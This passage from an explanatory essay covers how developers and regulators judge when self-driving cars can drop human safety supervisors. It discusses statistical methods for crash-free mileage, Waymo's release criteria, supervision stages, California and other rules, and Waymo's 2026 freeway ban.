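The engineers need a model of what the cyclist would have done if the car had kept going, because in the recording she may have been reacting to its braking. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, cite work by Schwall and colleagues that simulates the automated car's path and possible changes in other people's responses. They caution that the results depend on the model and may not be definitive. For example, if the simulated cyclist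 always notices the car and swerves back, the simulation will make the software look safer than it is. An early takeover adds uncertainty because the engineers have to simulate a longer stretch of traffic that never happened.

Small errors in the simulation can change the conclusion. Suppose supervisors take over 1,000 times in 5 million miles and prevent ten crashes, so the automation's true failure rate is two per million miles. If the simulation wrongly predicts a crash in 1% of the 990 harmless cases, the estimated rate roughly doubles. If it misses three of the ten crashes, the estimate falls to 1.4 per million miles, and the vehicle seems to meet the target comfortably.

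The simulation is more likely to go uncorrected when it wrongly judges a takeover unnecessary than when it wrongly predicts a crash, because engineers have a reason to re-examine every predicted crash and little reason to re-examine a takeover judged unnecessary. A developer could reduce this bias by setting the simulation's assumptions in advance and having outsiders review a sample of both kinds of result. Engineers can also test the simulator on events in which nobody took over, by starting the simulation a few seconds before the event and comparing its prediction with what happened. These checks would make the method more trustworthy, but they provide the least evidence about serious failures because those are rare.

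Counterfactual simulation also misses failures that supervisors never noticed, such as running a red light at an empty junction, because there is no takeover to simulate. Engineers have to search the recordings for these failures separately.

### Combining test miles with earlier evidence

The RAND calculation leaves out everything the developer knew before the road test, such as results from simulation and closed courses. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. An assessor states how likely different failure rates seem before the test, then updates those probabilities as the miles accumulate. But few assessors can justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and the answer depends heavily on those starting probabilities when there are no crashes.

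Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who makes one limited statement. The method then works out the least favourable conclusion consistent with it. In an example from *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), the assessor is 90% sure before the road test that a car will cause at most a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. The method assumes that if the assessor is wrong, the car is only slightly worse than a human driver, because that is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect by road testing.

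The odds that the car is safe therefore start at 9 to 1. To reach 95% confidence, they must rise 2.1-fold to 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 10% sure at the start, the odds must rise 171-fold from 1 to 9, which takes 476 million miles without a death. The last column below applies the same formula to the invented target, again with a goal a hundred times better than the target.

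| Belief before the road test | Death-free miles to match human drivers | Crash-free miles to show fewer than two crashes per million |
|---|---|---|
| None (RAND's method) | 275 million | 1.5 million |
| 90% sure of the goal | 69 million | 0.4 million |
| 10% sure of the goal | 476 million | 2.6 million |

A strong starting belief saves 206 million miles, so the developer needs good reasons for it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these could come from checking the simple safety subsystems mentioned earlier. That would be more convincing than general confidence in the engineering team. Even so, it is bold to claim 90% confidence that an untested car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the exchange that Chambers quotes, Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, says that under their method, confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified before it.

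### Extending the test one step at a time

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how likely a vehicle is to get through the next period without a mishap, a more modest goal than showing that it is safe for its whole life. Each safe period then justifies a limited extension of operation, a process they call "bootstrapping" confidence.

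Their method also starts from a partial belief, the probability that the automation has no dangerous faults, or so few that they hardly matter over the period in question. It then makes the least favourable assumption about the remaining probability. A very dangerous car would probably have crashed already, and one with an extremely rare fault will probably get through the next period without crashing. The worst case is a car between these two, dangerous enough to crash soon but still without a crash by luck.

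In one example, each test car drives 10,000 km a month. The developer is 80% sure that a car will have no more than one accident in 100 million km, and wants at least a 90% chance that the next stage will pass without an accident. The formula then allows the fleet to drive three times as far as it has already driven safely.

| Month | Cars | Car-months completed safely | Further car-months allowed |
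|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet stays at nine cars after the third month, the allowance lasts another 4.3 months. A stricter developer who wants a 95% chance that the next stage will be safe would have to start out 90% sure to get the same threefold extension. A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If the formula permits five times the past driving and the developer adds cars at a steady rate, a year of safe operation covers only about another year and a half.

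A test vehicle that has not crashed yet may still be unsafe. Koopman argues in *SCSC Talk* (2022) that using early mishap-free testing to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk. He says the same of arguments that the system is "probably perfect" and of phased releases of new software.

The numbers in the example support his objection. If the developer's belief is wrong and the car would crash 20 times per million miles without a supervisor, it has a 12% chance of crashing in the first month and an 80% chance of crashing by the end of the third. The scheme would probably reveal that the car was unsafe before the fleet grew large, but only through a crash. There is also no past driving to justify the first month, which rests entirely on the developer's initial belief. That belief guarantees only an 80% chance of avoiding an accident, less than the developer wanted.

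The initial belief is also very demanding, because one accident in 100 million km is less than a hundredth of the rate of two crashes per million miles. A car that exactly met the invented target would have a 15% chance of crashing during those first three months, so being sure that it meets the target would not be enough to justify those months.

Bootstrapping still helps limit the damage a wrong belief can do. A developer who expands from one car to nine takes a smaller risk than one who starts with a hundred. The first stages can also be supervised, with engineers counting every simulated crash as a mishap. The supervisor then protects the public from most of the failures that would prove the developer wrong. This answers part of Koopman's objection, though it depends on accurate simulation and does not make the first driverless mile safe. Bishop and his colleagues present the method as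 a way to manage early operation, and a single mishap eliminates the confidence gained so far.

Koopman proposes that developers build up a safety case instead of accumulating miles. A developer might, for instance, have to show that the car detects pedestrians on unlit roads before it drives there without a supervisor, however many miles it has driven elsewhere. If a test reveals a type of failure that the safety case overlooked, the developer has to revise the safety case even if nobody was hurt.

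### When the software or the city changes

All these calculations assume that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. Koopman (2025) writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any software update or change in the environment can invalidate earlier experience, and that updates may come weekly. A fleet of 100 cars driving 200 miles a day covers 100,000 miles in a five-day week. If the developer releases new software every week, each version will cover less than a tenth of the 1.5 million miles.

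Chambers takes the strictest position, that changing a single line of code or one parameter of a neural network invalidates any safety claim based on past operation. He points to the internet company Cloudflare, where one faulty firewall rule caused a global outage in July 2019. Small changes can do great harm, but discarding all earlier evidence after every change would mean ignoring thousands of situations that the new version probably handles the same way.

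Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a middle way, again using conservative Bayesian inference. In their numerical example, a car that has driven safely in a city in winter continues driving there in summer. The share of difficult traffic situations falls from 14% to 9%, so the assessor is 90% sure that the car is at least as safe in summer. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one situation in 1,000.

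After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident of this. Adding 1,000 earlier failure-free winter situations raises the figure to 89.9%. About 120 more summer situations would have the same effect, so each winter situation counts for roughly an eighth of a summer one. Additional winter driving helps less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe.

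A developer's new city is often harder to drive in than the old one. If it has more snow, more cyclists or narrower streets, there is no good reason to think the car will be at least as safe there, so this method cannot transfer the old evidence. The example also leaves the software unchanged, though Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to include software updates in future work.

Bishop and colleagues suggest that if a developer can convincingly show that a software update does not make the car less safe, miles driven before the update can count as though the new version had driven them, and any error will be on the cautious side. To test this, engineers could run the new software through every past failure and a large set of ordinary situations. This would catch many regressions, but it could miss a new fault in a situation that nobody thought to include. A developer about to withdraw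 supervisors should therefore stop changing the software for a while, so that at least some of the evidence comes from the version that will drive unsupervised.

How much of the old evidence remains useful also depends on how much detail the developer recorded. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that decides whether to allow a manoeuvre or intervene. In their illustration, it makes four errors in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarse record would show only the number of errors, so an assessor could not tell whether the monitor had braked for four shadows or overlooked four pedestrians. The difference would matter a great deal in a city with more pedestrians. They find that even an assessor who tries to use coarse records cautiously may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

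A more useful record would include the software version, sensor data and driving conditions for each decision. A developer entering a rainy city could then at least identify which of its earlier miles were driven in rain. Collecting this data for every decision may be impractical, but a developer that hasn't kept it cannot recreate it later.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo combines several types of evidence because no single type is sufficient. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that the company reviews before it approves a release for driving without a human on standby.

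| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start |
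| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each software bug |
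| Risk management | Remaining risks, and how quickly the company resolves them |
| Field safety | New problems during operation, and whether to suspend the service |

Only the predicted collision risk resembles the mileage calculation. Waymo compares the predicted crash rate with an adjusted rate for human drivers. It bases the prediction on real collisions, counterfactually simulated collisions and near misses, using data from testing and earlier operation. The prediction therefore draws on far more events than real crashes alone, but it also has the weaknesses of simulation described above.

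Collision avoidance testing covers dangers that a test fleet might not encounter for years. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), engineers run the proposed software through a set of simulated conflicts for the intended operating domain and measure collisions and serious injuries. They can compare the results with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the conflict, which is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. The results depend on whether the set includes the conflicts that matter, so engineers also track, as part of the high-severity review, how often they discover new kinds of dangerous situations. If they keep finding them, the set is probably incomplete.

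The people who run each method propose targets before the evaluation and report the results. A committee of senior leaders then recommends a decision, and a safety board makes it. The board also sets limits on the release, including the conditions it may drive in, how quickly it spreads through the fleet and how many miles it may cover in each city. These limits resemble the steps of bootstrapping, but they are based on much more evidence than a crash-free record. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle models.

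Outsiders cannot tell from the criteria how safe a release has to be, because Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets. They argue that industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure. They acknowledge that the criteria alone are not sufficient and that Waymo combines the results by judgement, with no fixed formula or ranking. Judgement is hard to avoid when weighing results about hackers against results about cyclists. But it leaves room for commercial pressure, and the same company builds, tests and approves the car. Waymo has a separate internal team write its safety case, which helps, although an outside reviewer with access to the data would be more independent.

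### How safe is safe enough

Developers have not agreed on a threshold. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found no generally effective way to define when an automated system is safe enough. One participant used structured safety arguments but still found it hard to decide what level of safety to argue for, partly because that is also an ethical and legal question.

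The simplest threshold is parity with human drivers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) reports that UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 both use human driving as their baseline. The EU regulation ties the criterion to the system's operating domain, but the UN regulation doesn't. The difference matters because a car that drives only on dry suburban streets should crash less often than the average human driver, who also drives in snow.

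Koopman warns that human crash rates vary widely with conditions and that companies have an incentive to choose a rate that makes their vehicles look good. A company that used the earlier estimate of one human crash in 200,000 miles, which includes unreported crashes, would need 600,000 crash-free miles instead of 1.5 million. That would be misleading if the company counted only the test fleet's crashes that were reported to the police.

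A developer could instead require the car to be better than human drivers by some margin. The margin allows for mistakes in the benchmark and the simulations, but demonstrating it takes more driving.

| Threshold | Crash-free miles | Death-free miles |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate as human drivers | 1.5 million | 275 million |
| Half the rate | 3 million | 550 million |
| A tenth of the rate | 15 million | 2.75 billion |

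A large test programme could demonstrate a margin of two for crashes, but no programme can drive enough miles to demonstrate even parity for deaths. Requiring a margin for deaths therefore mostly means requiring stronger evidence from simulation and engineering analysis. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes other possible benchmarks, including whether the system matches comparable systems already in use and whether further reductions in risk are feasible. Under the feasibility test, a car that already matches human drivers could still need a supervisor if the supervisor prevents crashes at a reasonable cost.

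The most demanding threshold is a full safety case, which requires more than a good crash rate. Koopman and Widen want automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in comparable conditions, without shifting risk onto vulnerable people, driving negligently or ignoring industry safety standards. *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) similarly combines testing with engineering rigour, feedback from operation and an open safety culture. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) argues that even the "absence of unreasonable risk", the standard Waymo uses, is too low, since it only means that a car is not dangerous enough to be recalled.

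A full safety case takes more work and leaves more room for disagreement than a single number, but it can show problems that don't appear in an average. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles, including 0.1 with pedestrians, while an automated car has one, including 0.2 with pedestrians. The car passes the parity test by a factor of two, yet it hits pedestrians twice as often. If most of those crashes happen after dark, the developer could justify removing supervisors during the day but would have to keep them at night until the car detects pedestrians better.

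## How supervisors are withdrawn and when they are brought back

Developers usually withdraw supervisors in stages, starting with certain roads or hours. They may first move the supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, then to a car that follows behind, then to a screen in an office, though few developers use every step. In the end nobody watches continuously, and remote staff help only when the car sends a request.

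### What the supervisor can still do

Each row of the table adds to the failures that the rows above it already leave uncovered.

| Where the person is | What the person can do | How fast | Failures no longer covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Steer, brake and accelerate | About 0.7 to 1.5 seconds if watching the road | Those faster than a human reaction |
| Passenger seat | Order a stop, perhaps grab the wheel | Similar for a button under the thumb, slower for the wheel | Those that call for steering or acceleration |
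| Following car | Order a stop by radio, help after a crash | Reaction time plus signal delay | Those hidden from behind by the test car |
| Remote screen, watching all the time | Order a stop, sometimes drive | Reaction time plus delay in both directions | Those outside the camera view or during a lost connection |
| Remote help on request | Answer the car's questions, suggest a route | Seconds to minutes | All those the car does not recognise |

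A monitor in the passenger seat can press a button to stop the car, but stopping is sometimes the wrong response. If the car has drifted into the oncoming lane, braking leaves it there. The button is also much less useful if it only signals the faulty software to pull over than if it applies the brakes directly.

A person driving two seconds behind a test car at 40 mph is 36 metres back. He can see whether its brake lights come on, and his car shields it from traffic behind. But the test car may block his view of a child stepping out in front of it.

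The last step removes the most protection. A remote helper can tell a car how to get around a parked lorry, but only after the car has recognised that it is stuck. Once nobody is watching, no human catches the failures that the car itself does not detect. A developer therefore needs the evidence required for fully driverless operation before taking this step, however many remote helpers it employs.

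### Watching from a distance

A remote watcher sits through the same uneventful hours as a supervisor in the car but has less information. He does not feel the car lurch or start to drift. He usually sees the road through the car's cameras, and if the automation relies on the same cameras, glare or dirt can impair both his view and the automation at once.

Transmission delay makes this worse. Suppose the video takes a quarter of a second to arrive and the command to brake takes another quarter to reach the car. At 40 mph, the car covers 9 metres in that half second. A surprised supervisor in the driver's seat had between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds to notice that the car was not braking in the earlier example of the broken-down van. With the delay, a remote supervisor would have 0.2 seconds at best, and often none.

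Remote supervision saves wages only if one person watches several cars. Suppose a supervisor monitors ten cars in a 30-second cycle, looking at each for three seconds. If a failure must be noticed within one second, the supervisor has a 13% chance of looking at the right screen in time, even without getting tired.

Giving a supervisor ten cars to watch instead of one may not keep him alert. He sees ten times as many failures but also ten times as much harmless traffic, so failures remain the same small share of what he sees. In the foggy-road simulator, drivers did worse when they had more cars to inspect. An alarm could direct the supervisor to the right screen, but only for problems the software has detected.

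A different weakness of help on request is that many cars may need it at once. If 100 cars each need one minute of help an hour, fewer than two helpers are busy on average, so five should usually be enough. But if a power cut turns off the traffic lights and all 100 cars need help at once, five helpers would take about 20 minutes to reach the last one. Waymo's robotaxis have shut down during a power outage in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

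### How Waymo, Tesla and Nuro emptied the driver's seat

Waymo began driverless tests in Phoenix in 2017 and received California's first permit for them in October 2018, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). The permit covered highways with 65 mph speed limits, but Waymo did not offer the public driverless freeway rides until November 2025. Dmitri Dolgov, its co-chief executive, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. A Waymo engineer added that crashes are more severe at freeway speeds, and that roadworks and police activity can look different on freeways. Waymo has published its readiness criteria, but not the targets a release must meet.

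Tesla withdrew its in-car monitors faster and published less. In January 2026, seven months after opening its Austin service, it announced the first rides without a monitor in the car. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* describes a video in which another Tesla follows the robotaxi. The man filming thought it was there "for validation", but nobody confirmed what its occupants were doing or whether they could intervene.

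The wider withdrawal came in August. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reports that Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced web app, recorded 170 rides in 54 cars in Austin over two weeks, none with a monitor on board. The count came from the app's creator, not from Tesla. Riders can report an empty seat, but they cannot see whether someone is driving the car remotely. Engadget notes that remote human drivers had been connected to some earlier rides that looked unsupervised.

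In July, Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles without a notable incident. Even if accurate, this is weak evidence. By the rule of thumb for crash-free driving, it shows with 95% confidence only that the rate of such incidents was below about eight per million miles. Tesla also decided which incidents counted as notable.

Nuro's withdrawal is easier to follow, because the company and its partners announced most of the steps.

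| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | People drive the Lucid test cars by hand |
| December 2025 | The automation drives, with a supervisor at the wheel |
| April 2026 | Uber employees ride along, still with a supervisor |
| May 2026 | California permits driverless testing |
| November 2026 | Driverless testing begins in four Bay Area cities |
| Early 2027 | Planned opening to the public |

The first step comes from Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025), and the April step from The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*. Most of the others come from Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*. According to Electrek, the permit allowed driverless tests by day or night, but only in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties and at up to 45 mph. Nuro waited about six months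 before using it. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the meantime Nuro tested the cars without a driver on a closed course in Las Vegas, with staged pedestrian encounters and vehicles that ignored right of way.

Nuro withdrew supervisors only where it thought the automation was ready. In Houston, its test cars still had operators behind the wheel in November, according to GeekRadar. Withdrawing them by location is sensible because the failure rate depends on the roads. But the press accounts of the change don't give the failure rate, the number of necessary takeovers or the supervised mileage, so outsiders can judge the order of the steps but not whether Nuro took the last one too early.

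Nuro's initial permits also protected passengers and pedestrians differently. Future Transport News explains that the company could test empty cars without a supervisor but needed one to carry passengers. Passengers, who had chosen to get in, were therefore sure of having a supervisor, while pedestrians could encounter a car without one.

### What the rules require

California requires separate permits for supervised testing, driverless testing and deployment (operation outside a test programme), according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Each kind of testing has a minimum of 50,000 test miles for light vehicles. For heavy vehicles the total is a million miles, at least 200,000 of them in California, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

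Fifty thousand miles is a low threshold. Even if the automation drives that far without failing, the developer can be 95% confident only that it fails fewer than 60 times per million miles. The developer therefore has to show that the automation is safe mainly through its safety case. The safety case must cover at least 14 areas, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) evaluates its substance, with outside experts if it wishes. Before deployment, the DMV must find that the automation poses no "unreasonable risk", a term that Covington notes the rules do not define.

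In November 2026, a developer in California had to show more evidence at each step, but the summaries by the California DMV, Sidley and Covington describe no requirement for stricter supervision in the middle stage, when failures have become infrequent, such as a second crew member or shorter shifts. A developer who accepts Koopman and Osyk's argument would have to write such measures into its own safety case, and the DMV could ask about them when evaluating it.

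Thirty-six companies hold a California permit to test with a driver, but only six have received one to test without a driver, according to a paper by the California State Assembly. Even so, driverless vehicles drove 4.192 million of the state's 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

To carry passengers, robotaxi companies also need permission from a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo applied in January 2026 to add new areas and a new vehicle, the Ojai, and the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved its updated passenger safety plan in August.

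In 2022, Beijing regulators let Baidu and Pony.ai move the safety operator from the driver's seat to the passenger seat and later to the back. In 2023, they let both companies run taxis with no staff on board. Moving the operator to the passenger seat is nearly the opposite of what Koopman and Osyk recommend for the middle stage, since it puts the operator further from the controls.

Britain's code of practice for trials, revised in 2023, lets the safety operator sit inside or outside the vehicle if they are ready and able to take over. The operator must be ready throughout the trial, so the code forbids careless supervision in the middle stage, but it does not require stricter supervision then. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers what happens after trials, and requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

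### Calling it driver assistance

Permit rules for automated vehicles do not cover driver assistance, so a company can try to avoid them by describing its system as driver assistance. In December 2016, Uber tested cars in San Francisco without a Californian permit, arguing that they needed constant human monitoring and so did not meet the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week. Uber moved the programme to Arizona, where the Tempe crash happened fifteen months later.

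Uber's argument would have exempted almost every supervised test from needing a permit, because an unfinished car always needs someone to monitor it. The SAE levels avoid this problem because they depend on what the developer intends the car to do. But only the developer knows its intentions, and it can delay declaring them. Whether a test needs a permit may then depend on how the company describes it, even if the car, software and person at the wheel are the same.

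Tesla owners who use Full Self-Driving are the largest example. They do much the same job as test drivers, as Stanford CIS found for early users, but need no test-driver training or safety case. In 2025 Tesla also began a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area under a charter-carrier permit instead of an automated-vehicle permit, with its own drivers supervising the software.

Regulators could decide whether the test rules apply by looking at what the company is doing. They cannot apply the rules to every car that helps with steering, because that would include millions of vehicles with ordinary lane-keeping. California already defines testing by its purpose, which Sidley quotes as "assessing, demonstrating, and validating" the automation's capabilities. If a company releases unfinished software to selected drivers and uses their trips to prepare the software for driving alone, the company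 is testing in that sense, whatever the system is called. The hard cases are products that a company sells as driver assistance and only later decides to develop further.

### Waymo leaves the freeways

In 2026 Waymo twice pulled its driverless cars off freeways because they drove into roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two sets of events that preceded the first withdrawal. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

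One man was riding through a construction zone that month when, he told CBS News, he saw the signs, lights and police in the distance and the car sped up. He recognised the failure within seconds but could not correct it. A supervisor at the wheel would very probably have braked in time. Remote help was of little use because the car had to request it, and the car had not detected a problem.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began updating their software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better and slow the car when it might be in one, and Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help there. The recall report mentions no period of supervised freeway driving between the update and the return, although Waymo may have had one. Bay Area riders seem to have waited longer, since on 30 July Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set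 to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, still expected the cars back "in the coming days".

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV modified Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November to ban its driverless cars from the state's freeways, and made the order public on 17 November. It called the driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard". Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets on the same day as the ban (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

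A spokesperson told Kelety that Waymo was "continuing freeway testing with trained autonomous specialists behind the wheel", but did not say where. By that account the Californian order covers driverless vehicles, which would still allow supervised tests in the state. However, Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) says the permitted tests are outside California. So people were again supervising Waymo's cars on American freeways in November, but it is unclear whether any of those freeways were in California.

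Before its driverless cars can return, Waymo must show the DMV that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The company filed another recall over closed lanes on 19 November and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Neither regulators nor the company could have found this problem from crash rates. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites the newspaper's own analysis that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. Eleven cars had entered closed freeway lanes since 1 October, according to *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026), and none hit anything. But eleven entries are too few to be reassuring. Even if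 each had carried a 24% chance of a crash, there would have been a 5% chance of no crashes at all.

Three of the eleven incidents happened on 9 November, three days after Waymo had narrowed the cars' operating domain to keep them away from freeway closures. Narrowing the domain is a natural alternative to bringing back supervisors, and it works well for a boundary on a map, such as a county line. But roadworks move every night, so unless the company knows of every closure in advance, a car can avoid closed lanes only by recognising them, which these cars had failed to do.

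### When to bring supervisors back

Supervisors should return after a crash wherever the same fault could cause another, even before engineers have worked out the cause. If a driverless car misjudges a cyclist at dusk, putting supervisors back only at that junction is not enough, because the car could misjudge cyclists elsewhere too. If another driver hits the car from behind at a red light, supervision usually doesn't need to change. A near miss can justify the same response as a crash, as the DMV evidently thought in November.

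California's rules now allow this kind of partial return. The California DMV says it can restrict the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, without revoking its permit. Earlier, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing after one of its driverless cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. When Cruise returned to the road in other states in 2024, it started with people driving by hand and then moved to supervised automation, as it had years before.

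The Waymo order was milder than that, but Philip Koopman still told the New York Times it was "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He also pointed out that robotaxi companies badly need freeways to reach airports. A company that loses its most valuable trips has a strong reason to consider a software fix sufficient, so it should decide what evidence will end the supervision before it starts collecting any.

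A software update can fail to fix the fault it was meant to correct. In late 2025 Waymo updated its cars to stop them from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but The Straits Times reports that most of the violations US investigators are examining came after that update. An update that should correct a dangerous fault therefore needs supervised driving in the situations where the fault appeared, and ordinary miles are a poor substitute. For example, to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes they meet, a developer would need 3,000 closures without an entry. If its supervised cars pass 20 closures a night, the test takes 150 nights. A million miles on open freeways might include hardly any closures.

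Staged closures on a test track and simulations can shorten this. They should come first, because a late takeover at a real construction site endangers the people working there. On the road, supervisors should take over as soon as the car fails to slow for the first cones. Engineers can then simulate whether the car would have entered the closed lane, and count it as a failure if so.

Supervisors who return to watch for a known fault have an easier job than those who watch a mature car for any fault. They know what the fault looks like and where to expect it, so they are much less likely to be surprised. They may still miss a different fault on a quiet stretch between two closures, especially if the car has otherwise driven well for months. A developer that brings supervisors back should therefore also bring back short stints and gaze monitoring.

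A new type of road calls for supervision even if nothing has gone wrong. When Waymo opened its freeway service, it had years of driverless experience in cities, but that experience was little evidence of how its vehicles would handle closed ramps and rolling police roadblocks. California requires a permit modification for seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation, and Covington warns manufacturers that a modification brings further mileage and safety-case requirements. Smaller changes, such as a new contractor who marks lane closures differently, can matter as much, and a permit rule is unlikely to list them all.

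Bringing supervisors back also requires cars they can drive and people trained for the job. Waymo could put specialists in the driver's seat because its cars still have steering wheels. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas by November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Lucid, Uber Edge Closer To Taking On Tesla’s Robotaxis* (2026). If the Cybercab develops a dangerous fault, Tesla can have someone watch from the passenger seat or remotely, test the software in another model (which would handle differently), or take the Cybercab off the road.
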